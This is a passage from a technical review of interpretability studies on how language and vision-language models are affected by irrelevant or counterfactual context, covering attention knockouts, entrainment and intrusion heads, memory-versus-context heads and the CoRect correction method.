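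A further experiment combined one relevant document with three distracting or three random ones. The final-layer states usually stayed close to those for the relevant document alone, and accuracy fell only moderately. On trivia questions that Gemma3-27B could answer without documents, it scored 90.4% with the relevant document alone, 82.6% with distracting documents added and 87.7% with random ones added. The model must have neutralised the extra documents for most of these questions.

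Yeh and Li interpret this as selective attention to the relevant document. But we would also expect a similar final state if the model had processed the distractors and cancelled their effect. The similarity also didn't hold on a set of yes-or-no questions, where a classifier detected with 98% accuracy whether Gemma3-27B had been given the additional distracting documents.

### Irrelevant images

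Vision-language models turn an image into a series of tokens and process them together with the text. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) put the images before the question, as in a retrieval prompt with passages first. They used 9,052 multiple-choice questions, each answerable from one image, and showed that image with up to five others. For most question sets, they screened out added images that could themselves support an answer, which makes counterfactual evidence less likely.

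Their stricter measure counts an answer as correct only if the model chooses it in every rotation of the answer options. On this measure, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 70.7% with the relevant image alone to 51.4% with five distractors.

To control for length, Huynh and colleagues replaced the distractors with black images of the same size, which kept the number and positions of the tokens the same. Averaged over three models and all option orders, five real distractors lowered accuracy by 13.3 points and five black images by 3.2, so the content of the images accounts for about three quarters of the loss. On one counting task, however, Qwen2.5-VL lost 5.2 points with real distractors and 4.0 with black images.

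Picking the wrong image seems to explain only part of the loss. When asked which image was relevant, Qwen2.5-VL chose correctly in 82% to 99% of cases with five distractors, depending on the question set. Telling it which image to use recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points it had lost, averaged over the option orders. When the model had chosen correctly and the researchers removed the other images, accuracy returned to normal.

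The test probably understates the value of naming the image, because the new prompt also changed the answering instructions. On one question set with a single distractor, naming the right image lowered the stricter score from 68.6% to 41.7%. The irrelevant image was present in both conditions, so it can hardly explain the drop.

### Which connections carry the harm

Huynh and colleagues then used attention knockout on Qwen2.5-VL, which has 28 layers. They selected 2,323 questions that the model answered correctly with the relevant image alone but not with five distractors added. The table gives the share of these failures that each knockout repaired.

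| Blocked connection | Layers 0–8 | Layers 9–17 | Layers 18–27 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From distractor images to all other tokens | 34% | 56% | 7% | 76% |
| From distractor images to the text after the images | 19% | 47% | 7% | 57% |
| From distractor images to the final position only | 3% | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| From all earlier tokens to each image | 29% | 10% | 3% | 12% |

Blocking the text tokens from attending to the distractors in layers 9 to 17 repaired 47% of failures. Blocking only the final position repaired 3%, so the larger gain depends on the other text tokens (the question, the answer options and the formatting instructions). Attention patterns fit this explanation. At the final position, at most 13% of attention went to images in any layer, while attention to the question peaked at 46% in layer 14.

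The 3% result doesn't rule out direct reading, because the route through the question was not blocked. To isolate that indirect route, an experimenter would have to block every text token except the final one.

The last row of the table shows results for an existing remedy that blocks attention between images. Applied in layers 9 to 17, it repaired 10% of failures but disrupted 57% of correct answers, compared with 5% for the text knockout. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the remedy also blocks attention from the relevant image to everything before it, including the opening instructions, which alone could disrupt correct answers.

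In layers 0 to 8, however, masking between images repaired more failures than blocking the text did (29% against 19%). Some of the early harm may therefore pass through the relevant image's tokens, and a distractor passage could similarly act through the gold passage. Blocking the text worked best in the middle layers, where the question's tokens probably gather relevant information.

Blocking all the distractors' connections in every layer still left 24% of failures. No other token could then receive information from the distractors, so the remaining failures probably come from the altered positions or the extra markers between images.

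Huynh and colleagues ran the same knockouts on 4,118 questions where the model ignored the distractors, answering correctly both with and without them. Blocking attention from the text to the distractors in layers 9 to 17 made only 5% of these answers wrong. The 95% that stayed correct fit both the "never read" and the "cancelled" routes, because the knockout would remove both the harmful information and the need to cancel it.

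### Training for the same answer

Knockout requires someone to label the distractors in advance. Huynh and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-VL to give the same distribution over the answer options with and without distractors. The loss was

L = CE + (λ/4) Σ KL(p(0) ‖ p(N)), summing over N = 1, 2, 4 and 8 distractors.

CE is the usual penalty for wrong answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p(N), the distribution with N distractors, is from p(0), the distribution with the relevant image alone. Training treats p(0) as a fixed target, which stops the model from reducing the penalty by making its answers without distractors worse. The weight λ was 1 in the best version.

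With five distractors, accuracy on the stricter measure rose from 51.4% to 67.0%. Training on the same examples without the KL term raised it to 64.1%, so exposure to distractors produced most of the gain. The KL term seems to have helped more on the counting task, where training without it lowered accuracy.

After training, the question's tokens attended less to distractors and more to the relevant image, especially in layers 9 to 17, both with and without the KL term. This shift fits the knockout results, but it is descriptive evidence, and all the reported knockouts were run on the original model. The loss has no attention term, so the model could also have learned to cancel some of the distractors' influence in later layers.

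### The evidence by depth

None of the four studies traces whole retrieved passages that a model ignored. Yeh and Li compared states for such passages without intervening. Huynh and colleagues intervened on ignored distractors, but their distractors were images. The table separates harmful from ignored distractors where the studies allow it.

| Relative depth | Position | Evidence | Harmful or ignored? | Study |
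|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | All tokens that can read the distractor sentences | Causal: blocking attention raises accuracy | Mixed sample, but the gains come from harmful cases | Lepori and colleagues |
| First layer | Replaced numbers | Causal: largest patching effects | Not separated, and not distractor passages | Garg and Beck |
| From about a third, in the ten-layer model | Unreplaced numbers, then the final position | Causal: patching effects move here | Not separated, and not distractor passages | Garg and Beck |
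| About half | Final position | Correlational: random documents separate from the rest | Not separated | Yeh and Li |
| From about three quarters | Final position | Correlational: relevant and distracting documents partly separate | Not separated | Yeh and Li |
| First third | Text after the images | Causal: knockout repairs 19% of failures | Harmful | Huynh and colleagues |
| Middle third | Text after the images | Causal: knockout repairs 47% of failures | Harmful | Huynh and colleagues |
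| Middle third | Text after the images | Causal: knockout disrupts 5% of correct answers | Ignored | Huynh and colleagues |
| Last third | Text after the images | Causal: knockout repairs 7% of failures | Harmful | Huynh and colleagues |

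## Through which attention heads does a distractor change the answer?

Only attention heads move information between positions, so a distractor must act through some of them to change the answer. Researchers have searched for two kinds. Entrainment heads raise the scores of words that appear in the context, such as "Lindqvist" in the Halden prompt. Intrusion heads attend to irrelevant text while their direct support for the correct answer falls. Either effect can occur without the other, because support for a wrong name can rise without support for the right one falling.

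### Measuring contextual entrainment

Niu and colleagues measured how adding a short context changes the logits of the correct answer and of a token from that context. The table shows the average changes for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Context | Correct answer | Context's token |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of fact about something else | +0.75 | +4.08 |
| Fact of an unrelated kind | −1.23 | +4.92 |
| Single random word | −1.17 | +4.01 |

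The context's token gains at least four points in every row, while the correct answer gains in one row and loses in the other two. False statements about another subject promoted their token more than true ones did. The context's content therefore affects the size of the increase, but the increase occurs even when that content is irrelevant.

Entrainment differs from the copying that induction heads do. An induction head completes a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, it promotes "B". Entrainment promotes even a random word from earlier in the context, without any repeated neighbour.

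### A learned mask for 1,024 heads

To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues attached an on-off switch to each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the switches by gradient descent and left the model's weights alone. Each switch has one learnable number. At every training step, the procedure adds random noise to this number and turns the head on or off according to the result. An on-off choice has no useful gradient, so the procedure calculates gradients as if the switch were a smooth dial. A head that is off adds nothing to the residual stream. Training minimises

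loss = logit(distractor) − logit(correct) + λ · (average probability that a head is off).

The last term keeps the set small. Because the switches are trained together, the search can find heads that compensate for one another, which testing one head at a time would miss.

For questions about capital cities, the search selected 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. The table shows the average effect of zeroing them on test questions, where the context names another country's capital.

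| Heads | Context | Correct logit | Distractor logit | Difference | Distractor's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All active | No | 19.51 | 8.75 | 10.76 | 1,757 |
| All active | Yes | 20.68 | 12.99 | 7.69 | 38 |
| 36 zeroed | No | 19.49 | 7.87 | 11.62 | 1,707 |
| 36 zeroed | Yes | 21.21 | 8.01 | 13.20 | 1,290 |

The correct answer had an average rank of 1.00 in all four conditions, so the model neutralised these distractors even with every head active. The distractors still affected its output. The context's city gained 4.24 points and rose from about 1,757th place to 38th, which rules out the "never read" route for these prompts. The correct answer stayed first because it started with a large lead. This is one of the few results on distractors that a model neutralised.

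With the 36 heads zeroed, the same context raised the wrong city's logit by only 0.14. The final logit difference of 13.20 is larger than the original model's 10.76 without any context, so zeroing does more than undo the harm. One reason is that the context still raised the correct answer's logit by 1.72. Another may be that the training loss rewards widening the gap without limit, even past the clean run's value.

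Niu and colleagues report that zeroing these heads has little effect on the model's other abilities, but this depends on how accuracy is measured. When asked which country a landmark is in, without a distractor, the model ranked the correct answer first 72.0% of the time before zeroing and 54.5% after. It ranked the correct answer in the top three about as often after zeroing (91.0%) as before (89.5%). Niu and colleagues consider first-place accuracy unstable because some questions have several right answers. However, their top-three and top-ten scores for the altered model are identical on all 15 kinds of question, which may be a reporting error.

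### Relation-specific heads or shared heads?

The search found a different set of heads for each relation, or kind of fact. The sets ranged from 30 heads for countries' languages to 110 for products and their makers. Niu and colleagues conclude that entrainment heads are specific to a relation. Zeroing the capital-city heads also worked on other relations, but usually less well. On questions about a country's largest city, it raised the logit difference from 8.68 to 13.27, almost as much as zeroing that relation's own heads (13.35). On products, it raised the difference from 3.62 to 7.42, compared with 16.47 for zeroing that relation's own heads.

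However, the search also gives different results when repeated on the same relation. Five further runs on capital cities each selected between 60 and 96 heads. Any two of these runs shared 32% to 55% of the heads that either had selected. Random sets of the same sizes would share 3% to 5%, so the runs agree far more than chance. But because runs on one relation differ this much, finding different heads for two relations is weak evidence that the relations use separate mechanisms.

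Two later papers looked for heads that many relations share. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured how much a context *c* before a question *q* raises the probability of the whole context sentence as a response:

E(c) = mean log P(c(i) | c, q, c(1…i−1)) − mean log P(c(i) | q, c(1…i−1)), averaging over the sentence's tokens *i*.

A value of 2 means that each token becomes about seven times as probable on average. They trained a separate mask for each of 16 relations and selected the heads that at least 8 masks turned off. This left 2% to 4% of the heads in each of six models.

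| Heads zeroed | Entrainment | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Random, same number as shared | 2.01 | 73.4% | 58.8% |
| Each relation's own | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |
| Shared | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% |

The claim that 2% to 4% of heads suffice needs qualifying, because zeroing the shared heads only about halves entrainment. Entrainment also accounts for only part of the accuracy loss. With the relation-specific masks, which removed nearly all entrainment, a distractor still lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, compared with 16.8 points without masks.

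Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, trained one mask on a mixture of 19 relations instead of combining separate masks. Each prompt paired a true fact with a parallel question, such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They ranked the heads of Llama-3.1-8B by mask score and zeroed the top ones. Zeroing 20 heads recovered 21% of the lost logit difference, zeroing 40 recovered 72%, and zeroing 80 (8% of the total) recovered 146%.

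In separate searches on each relation, 75 of these 80 heads appeared in at least one relation's top 80. About 63 would appear by chance, because 19 random sets of 80 cover most of the model's heads. The average overlap is better evidence, since a single relation's set shared about 33 heads with the mixed set, while a random set would share about 6. The sets found for one relation also worked better on similar relations than on dissimilar ones. Zheng and Shi conclude that each search finds a shared core of heads and some that suit the relation.

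The three papers aren't measuring quite the same thing:

| | Niu and colleagues | Liu and Chu | Zheng and Shi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Logits of the next token | Probability of the whole context sentence | Logit difference for the next token |
| Search | One relation at a time | One relation at a time, then a vote | All relations together |
| Heads | 30 to 110 in one model | 2–4% in each of six models | 80 in the main model |
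| Prompts in the evaluation | All test prompts | All test prompts | Only those where the distractor lowered the logit difference by at least 0.5 |

The filter in the last cell removed 558 of 2,280 test prompts, including those where the distractor had almost no effect. The remaining prompts show which heads can harm the answer, but not whether those heads are inactive when the model ignores a distractor.

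Zeroing also exaggerates what the shared heads contribute. When Zheng and Shi replaced the heads' outputs at the final position with those from the clean run, recovery was 60%. Zeroing the heads at every position gave 146%. Some of that gap may be due to the additional positions, but replacement tests the distractor's contribution more directly because it preserves what the heads normally contribute.

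### Irrelevant text before a bare question

Entrainment explains why a word in the distractor gets a higher logit, but not why the correct answer's logit often falls. Kukreja and colleagues studied this fall in five base models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL. They compared a question alone with the same question preceded by added text, which they call a prefix. The irrelevant prefixes were sentences of about 12 tokens or Wikipedia paragraphs of about 100 tokens. A filter rejected paragraphs that mentioned the subject or the answer, or contained words close in meaning to the answer.

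Unlike the Halden prompt, these prompts contain no gold passage, so the models answer from parametric knowledge. The standard procedure also chose the most damaging prefix for each question. Choosing a random or median prefix instead produced the same pattern in the model's components, but less damage overall.

For "The capital of Germany is", the logit for "Berlin" changed as follows:

| Prefix | Change for "Berlin" |
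|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

In this example, a longer sentence about computers lowers the correct answer's logit almost as much as a false answer does. But raw logits can mislead, as the averages over all factual questions show. "Lead" is the correct answer's logit minus its strongest competitor's.

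| Model | Short prefix: correct logit | Short prefix: lead | Long prefix: correct logit | Long prefix: lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.20 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.71 | −0.11 | −1.57 | −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 | +0.33 | −0.48 | −0.79 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −0.32 | −1.72 | −1.26 |

A short prefix lowers the correct answer's score in Llama by 1.45 points but its lead by only 0.28, so the scores of its closest competitors must have fallen too. Long prefixes reduce the lead more. Qwen's answers improve with a short prefix, so there is no loss to explain.

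### From the prefix to the final position

The account that Kukreja and colleagues call the Intrusion Pathway starts at the subject of the question. At "Germany", the MLPs add support for words associated with Germany, and this support stays nearly the same when an irrelevant prefix comes first. So the fall for "Berlin" doesn't have to mean that the model has lost information about Germany. The MLPs also add associated words at the tokens of the irrelevant prefix, so the model processes "Computers" much as it processes "Germany". Both findings are descriptive, because they come from projecting MLP outputs onto word directions.

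Copying heads then carry the prefix's words to the final position. In a causal test, the researchers kept a head's attention weights fixed and swapped what it read at one token for what it would read at another. The head's output moved towards the new token in all five models. In a second test, they removed the repeated cue that an induction head would need, and the copying heads kept 7% to 26% of their support for the copied word. Some heads copied a blend of several prefix words, weighted by attention.

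This copying doesn't explain the fall in the correct answer's logit. Blocking eight copying heads in each model from attending to an irrelevant prefix changed that logit by between −0.01 and +0.11.

Other heads seem to attend selectively. The researchers chose ten middle-layer heads per model, called relational readers, that attend to the answer in a gold passage. These heads gave 19% to 27% of their attention to that answer and about 1% to unrelated filler. This difference is partly due to the selection, which favoured heads that gave little attention to irrelevant text. The relational readers also attended strongly to a city name that appeared outside any statement about capitals. In the Halden prompt, they might well attend to "Lindqvist", a name of the right type.

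### Avoiding a source without removing its influence

The relational readers largely avoid the irrelevant prefix, yet the correct answer still loses support. To see whether the middle layers carry the harm anyway, Kukreja and colleagues intervened on every attention head in the middle third of the layers, in two ways:

- They replaced the heads' outputs at the final position with those from the run without a prefix. This restored 41% to 90% of the lost correct logit in four of the models.
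- They blocked the same heads from attending to the prefix from the final position. This raised the correct logit by at most 0.17.

The 41–90% range excludes Qwen, where the replacement removed most of the gain from the short prefix but had no clear effect with the long one (−6%, confidence interval −56% to 17%).

The difference between the two interventions supports the claim that a source can influence a head that does not attend to it. A middle-layer head at the final position can place no attention on "Computers are useful" and still produce a different output, because the question tokens have already attended to that sentence. Earlier layers may also have changed the final position's own state. Either change can affect where the head attends and what information it retrieves. In the image experiments by Huynh and colleagues, blocking only the final position also repaired few errors.

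The replacement outputs, however, come from a prompt with no prefix, so they undo every effect of the extra text, including changes in length and position, not just the effect of its content. A donor run with harmless filler of the same length would separate the effect of content from the others.

Replacing the middle layers' outputs also isn't selective. With a gold passage as the prefix, it removed 45% to 87% of the passage's benefit in the same four models and 33% in Qwen. The middle layers therefore carry both the useful and the harmful effects of context.

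### How the intrusion score works

To look for a more specific target, Kukreja and colleagues gave each head an intrusion score:

s(h) = average of a(h) · max(0, D(h, clean) − D(h, distractor)).

Here a(h) is the share of the head's attention from the final position that goes to the irrelevant prefix, and D(h) is the head's direct contribution to the correct answer's logit. For example, if a head gives the prefix 30% of this attention and its direct contribution to the logit for "Berlin" falls from 0.8 to 0.3, its score for that question is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The score is zero if the head gives the prefix no attention or if its direct contribution does not fall.

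The score shows that attention and lost support occur together, but it doesn't establish that one causes the other. In four of the five models, most of the top 20 heads were in the last third of the layers (17 in Llama). In GPT-2 XL, 10 of the top 20 were in those layers.

The researchers then split a head's output into two parts, o = P + U. P is what the head reads from the prefix, and U is what it reads from everything else, including the question. They applied the split to 20 high-scoring heads per model, after excluding heads important for reading gold passages. For short prefixes, the changes in direct contribution were:

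| Model | Correct answer: total | Correct answer: prefix part | Distractor's words: total | Distractor's words: prefix part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.06 | 0.00 | +0.29 | +0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.07 | −0.01 | +0.28 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.25 | +0.07 | +2.32 | +2.19 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.66 | 0.00 | +2.21 | +1.51 |
| GPT-2 XL | −2.95 | −0.04 | +7.08 | +5.22 |

The prefix part contributes almost nothing to the fall in support for the correct answer. When a head reads "Computers", its support for "Berlin" falls because the rest of its output becomes weaker, not because it writes a vector that opposes "Berlin". The prefix part accounts for most of the extra support for the distractor's words in four models, though only narrowly in Llama, and for about a third in Mistral.

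The weaker non-prefix part has at least two possible causes. A head that attends more to the prefix must attend less to other positions, and the states it reads may also have changed. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the largest loss came from what the heads read at the final position, whose state already includes the effects of earlier layers. Some of the damage in these heads may therefore have started in those layers.

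A control with neutral filler weakens the result further. Compared with filler of the same length, irrelevant text still promoted its own words, but much of the drop in the heads' support for the correct answer disappeared. Any text before the question may reduce that support, regardless of its content.

Replacing the heads' outputs gives causal evidence that they affect the answer. In Llama, inserting the clean outputs of the top 20 intrusion heads recovered 24% of the loss in the correct logit with short prefixes and 23% with long ones, while random sets of 20 heads recovered 2% or less. Most of the loss, however, passes through other components as well or instead.

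### Why masking does two things at once

Inserting clean outputs needs a run without the distractor, which isn't available when a system answers a real question. Kukreja and colleagues therefore blocked the final position from attending to the prefix, only in the selected heads. Like any attention knockout, this increases the head's other attention weights. If *a* is the attention the head would have given to the prefix, and its inputs are held fixed, the output becomes U/(1 − a), and the change is

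o(masked) − o = −P + [a/(1 − a)] · U.

The mask removes the prefix's contribution to a head's output and also amplifies the contribution of everything else the head attends to. Suppose a head gives the prefix 30% of its attention. The prefix adds 0.4 to "Computers" and nothing to "Berlin", while the other text adds 0.7 to "Berlin". With the mask, support for "Computers" falls to zero, and support for "Berlin" rises to 0.7/0.7 = 1.0 only because the remaining 70% of attention is scaled up to 100%.

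The researchers tested removal and amplification separately. The table gives the change in the log-probability of the correct answer with long prefixes.

| Model | Remove prefix part | Amplify the rest | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.018 | −0.002 | −0.022 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.016 | +0.029 | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.064 | +0.035 | −0.016 |
| Pythia-6.9B | +0.051 | +0.013 | +0.064 |
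| GPT-2 XL | +0.156 | +0.139 | +0.277 |

The combined change makes the correct answer about 32% more probable in GPT-2 XL, but the effects in the newer models are tiny. In Mistral, removing the distractor's content made the correct answer slightly less probable, so the whole gain came from amplification. Scaling up the heads' entire output, including the prefix part, helped Mistral more than the combined change did (+0.038). A successful mask therefore doesn't prove that the distractor's content in those heads caused the harm.

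Intrusion heads seem to read the prefix directly, at least in Mistral, Pythia and GPT-2 XL. In those three models, replacing the prefix's keys and values with those of filler raised the correct answer's log-probability. Intrusion heads might also attend to the prefix because copying heads had already put its words into the final position's state, but replacing that contribution to the intrusion heads' queries changed the correct answer's log-probability by no more than 0.005.

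### Are these different heads?

None of the top 20 intrusion heads in Llama-3.1-8B is among the 36 capital-city entrainment heads. This lack of overlap, which Kukreja and colleagues present as a sign that the two populations differ, is weak evidence because 20 random heads would include an average of 0.7 entrainment heads, and none about half the time. The top 150 intrusion heads include 7 entrainment heads, and chance would give about 5. Depth is better evidence of a difference, since 17 of the 20 intrusion heads are in the last third of the layers, compared with 3 of the 36 entrainment heads. The comparison also covers only one published entrainment set and one 29-head reproduction, even though reruns of that search vary a good deal.

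Some of the heads through which a distractor changes the answer are also retrieval heads, which copy the answer from a gold passage. The top 20 of each kind shared 3 to 6 heads, depending on the model. Most are different, but the three shared heads in Llama are more than the 0.4 expected by chance. The researchers removed the top retrieval heads from the sets used for masking.

The masking result is more convincing than the overlap. With a gold passage as the prefix, masking 20 intrusion heads lowered the correct answer's log-probability by 0.007 to 0.024, while masking the heads that ranked high only for retrieval lowered it by 0.075 to 0.189. The selected intrusion heads therefore contribute little to reading a gold passage.

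Retrieval prompts usually contain both irrelevant text and gold passages. When the researchers put an irrelevant prefix and a gold passage in the same prompt and masked both, the correct answer became less probable in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The mask doesn't identify which text is irrelevant, so that information has to come from another source.

### From short facts to retrieved passages

Kukreja and colleagues selected about ten intrusion heads per model using short factual prompts, then kept the same heads for four harder tasks. GSM-DC and GSM-IC consist of school mathematics problems with irrelevant quantities or sentences added. HotpotQA questions need two supporting passages, and the researchers added Wikipedia paragraphs that don't support the answer. PubMedQA questions are each about a medical abstract, to which the researchers added irrelevant ones. The table shows the share of lost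 accuracy that each intervention recovered, averaged over the models tested.

| Task | Mask about 10 heads | Mask 20 heads | Replace the final position's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Mean | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

Masking 20 heads worked less well, probably because that set included heads that also read useful context. HotpotQA, the closest of the four tasks to ordinary retrieval, recovered least under both the ten-head mask and the replacement. However, the appendix gives a different figure for PubMedQA's recovery with ten heads, 45.3%, which is below HotpotQA's and would lower the four-task mean to about 52%.

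The 57% is also hard to reconcile with the results on factual prompts. In Llama, short prefixes lowered the correct logit by 1.45 on average and long ones by 1.88. Masking the ten heads raised it by only 0.009 and 0.015, less than 1% of the drop in each case, even though the researchers had selected the heads using the same type of prompt. Small effects could accumulate on the harder tasks, where the distractors resemble the useful text and some problems require long written solutions, but this explanation would need a separate test.

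The HotpotQA scores show that the benefit depended strongly on the number of distractors.

| Model | Added paragraphs | Accuracy without them | Accuracy with them | With about 10 heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 68% | 44% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 68% | 22% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 68% | 18% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 72% | 50% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 72% | 26% | 48% |
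| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 72% | 22% | 52% |

With four added paragraphs, the mask didn't help Llama and slightly hurt Qwen. With six, it helped both a great deal, and masked Llama scored higher than it had with four paragraphs. A mask that removed a steady share of the distractors' influence shouldn't produce this pattern. The unmasked scores for HotpotQA and PubMedQA are all even percentages, while many of the masked scores are odd, so the two conditions may have used different numbers of questions.

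With only two added paragraphs, three of the four models did at least as well as they had without them. They must have neutralised the distractors on most questions, apart from any distractors that helped. These cases had no loss to recover, so they don't count towards the 57%.

### A repair at the final position

The largest recovery, 97.6%, came from replacing the whole residual stream at the final position with the state from a matched clean run, at every step of generating the answer. Kukreja and colleagues call this an oracle because producing the clean run requires knowing in advance which text to leave out.

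They made the replacement at layer 30 in Llama, Mistral and Pythia, and at layer 26 in Qwen. Only two layers remained in each case, so we would expect a recovery close to 100% wherever the damage began. The result shows that the last two layers don't reintroduce much harm from the distractor.

Recovery above 100% on GSM-IC means the patched models did better than they did without any distractor. The average covers two models, and the excess comes from Llama, which scored 67% with the patch and 64% on clean prompts. In a separate GSM-IC test that checked only the first token of the answer, Llama-3.1-70B scored 57.8% without distractors, 40.8% with them and 65.6% with the patch. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that the restored final state can combine with useful information still present at other positions.

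Replacing the outputs of a third of the layers at a time gives some information about depth. On the factual prompts with long prefixes, replacing both attention and MLP outputs at the final position had these effects on the lost correct logit:

| Model | Early third | Middle third | Late third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 60% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 4% | 74% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 25% | 107% |
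| Pythia-6.9B | 1% | 56% | 87% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 59% | 69% |

Early layers may still contribute to the error, despite the low figures for the early third. These interventions change only the final position, and the prefix could be altering the states of the question's tokens in those layers. If the final position attends to the altered tokens in the middle layers, replacing its later outputs will repair the answer even though the error began at the question's tokens. An experimenter could locate any such early effect by patching only the question's tokens, layer by layer, with states from a run that has harmless filler in place of the distractor.

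## What happens when a passage states a false answer?

A model could neutralise a distractor passage by checking whether it is relevant to the question, but a counterfactual passage would pass that check. In the prompt "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?", the first sentence has the right subject, relation and type of answer, so heads that select text by relevance, like the filter heads that Sharma and colleagues found, would probably select it.

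To answer "Paris" when a passage states a false answer, the model needs another source, either its parametric knowledge or another passage. It has no parametric knowledge of the answer to the Halden prompt, so if the only passage there said that Lindqvist designed the Observatory, the model could not detect the error. Most experiments on counterfactual passages therefore use facts the model learned in training. They test how a recalled answer competes with one copied from the passage, so they provide only indirect evidence about how a model ignores the Library passage.

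Later components can make "Paris" the top-scoring answer by raising its score or by lowering the score of "Rome", but only the second removes support for the false answer.

### Recalled and copied answers

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, on 10,000 facts that it completes correctly on its own. They put a false version before each one, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 scored the false answer above the true one in 96% of cases, and the larger Pythia-6.9B did so in about 70%. The word "Redefine" is a cue to accept the statement, so these rates may overstate the effect of an ordinary false passage.

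The logit lens showed support for "Google" at that word's position in early layers, and support for "Apple" at the word "iPhone". Attention then carried both to the final position. After about the fifth layer, the false answer, "Google", had more support than "Apple", and the gap generally widened in later layers.

Two heads in the last two layers attended mainly to the false answer and lowered its logit. They accounted for about 70% of the direct support that attention heads gave to true answers over false ones. McDougall and colleagues described this behaviour, called copy suppression, in one of the two heads.

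Ortu and colleagues intervened on the two heads in opposite ways:

- Disabling both lowered the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.
- Multiplying their attention from the final position to the false answer by five raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. The change came after the softmax, so it left all other attention weights alone.

These heads can therefore cancel a copied false answer, but in the unmodified model they changed the outcome in only about 3.5% of cases. The same multiplication in three Pythia heads raised the share of true answers from 30% to 50%. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results on both models but found that the heads in Llama-3.1-8B were much less specialised.

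### Memory heads and context heads

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) used prompts like the one about France and Rome. GPT-2 XL answered from memory in 59% of cases, which they analysed separately from the cases where it repeated the passage's answer. The memory cases are the closest counterpart here to a neutralised distractor.

When the model answered "Paris", blocking the final position from attending to "Rome" in the middle-to-late layers made "Paris" more probable. The false answer had therefore influenced the final position even though the model didn't give it, which rules out the "never read" route for these cases as a group. Blocking attention to the word "France" in the false passage made "Paris" less probable, so the passage also helped the model recall the true answer by mentioning the country again.

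Jin and colleagues then looked for memory heads, which support the recalled answer, and context heads, which support the passage's answer. They scored each head by path patching, using a second prompt in which an "unknown" token replaced the false answer. They then zeroed the highest-scoring heads of one kind at a time. Averaged over eight models, zeroing context heads raised the share of answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%. Zeroing memory heads raised the share of answers from the passage from 50.3% to 88.8%.

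This is strong causal evidence that the heads affect which source the model's answer comes from. But zeroing a memory head removes support for "Paris", so an answer of "Rome" doesn't show that the head had been suppressing "Rome".

The division into two kinds of head also looks too simple. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* reports that highly influential heads can contribute to memory and context at the same time. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), later work found that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and that the combined effect of several interventions isn't necessarily the sum of their separate effects.

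A second passage can replace memory as the source of the true answer. Jin and colleagues put a true sentence about the capital before the false one, and GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6% of the time. Knockout results indicated that the model copied "Paris" from the true sentence instead of recalling it. Parametric knowledge may still have determined which sentence it copied. If the country were invented, the model would have no such knowledge to help it choose between the two sentences.

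### CoRect and the deep MLPs

Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026), in *CoRect*, address the opposite failure, in which the passage is right but the model answers from outdated or mistaken memory. They argue that attention brings in the passage's answer and that MLPs in deep layers then overwrite it. They used the logit lens to follow the correct answer through the layers on 500 questions involving a conflict. In 282 cases it ranked first at some layer but was not the final prediction, and in 128 of those it lost first place only at the last layer.

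This result is descriptive, and the criterion for counting an answer is loose, since the answer only has to rank first at any one layer. Ma and colleagues don't report how often other words from the passage briefly rank first. They acknowledge that some of the changes may be legitimate reasoning.

Their method corrects the model while it writes each token:

1. Run the model on the full prompt, and again on the instructions alone. For question answering, use the logit lens at each of the last ten layers to score how much the full prompt raises each token *v*: S(v,l) = log P(v | full prompt, l) − log P(v | instructions, l).
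2. Average the scores over these layers. Among the top candidates, choose a target token *t* by combining this average with the attention that the last layer gives to each candidate's occurrences in the context.
3. Use direct logit attribution to find every layer where the MLP output m(l) lowers the target's score, meaning that m(l) · u(t) is negative, with u(t) the target's logit vector.
4. Cancel that part of the output by adding −[m(l) · u(t) / ‖u(t)‖²] u(t).

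The second run omits both the question and the passage. A token can therefore score highly because the question alone leads the model to recall it, although the attention term gives more weight to tokens that appear in the context.

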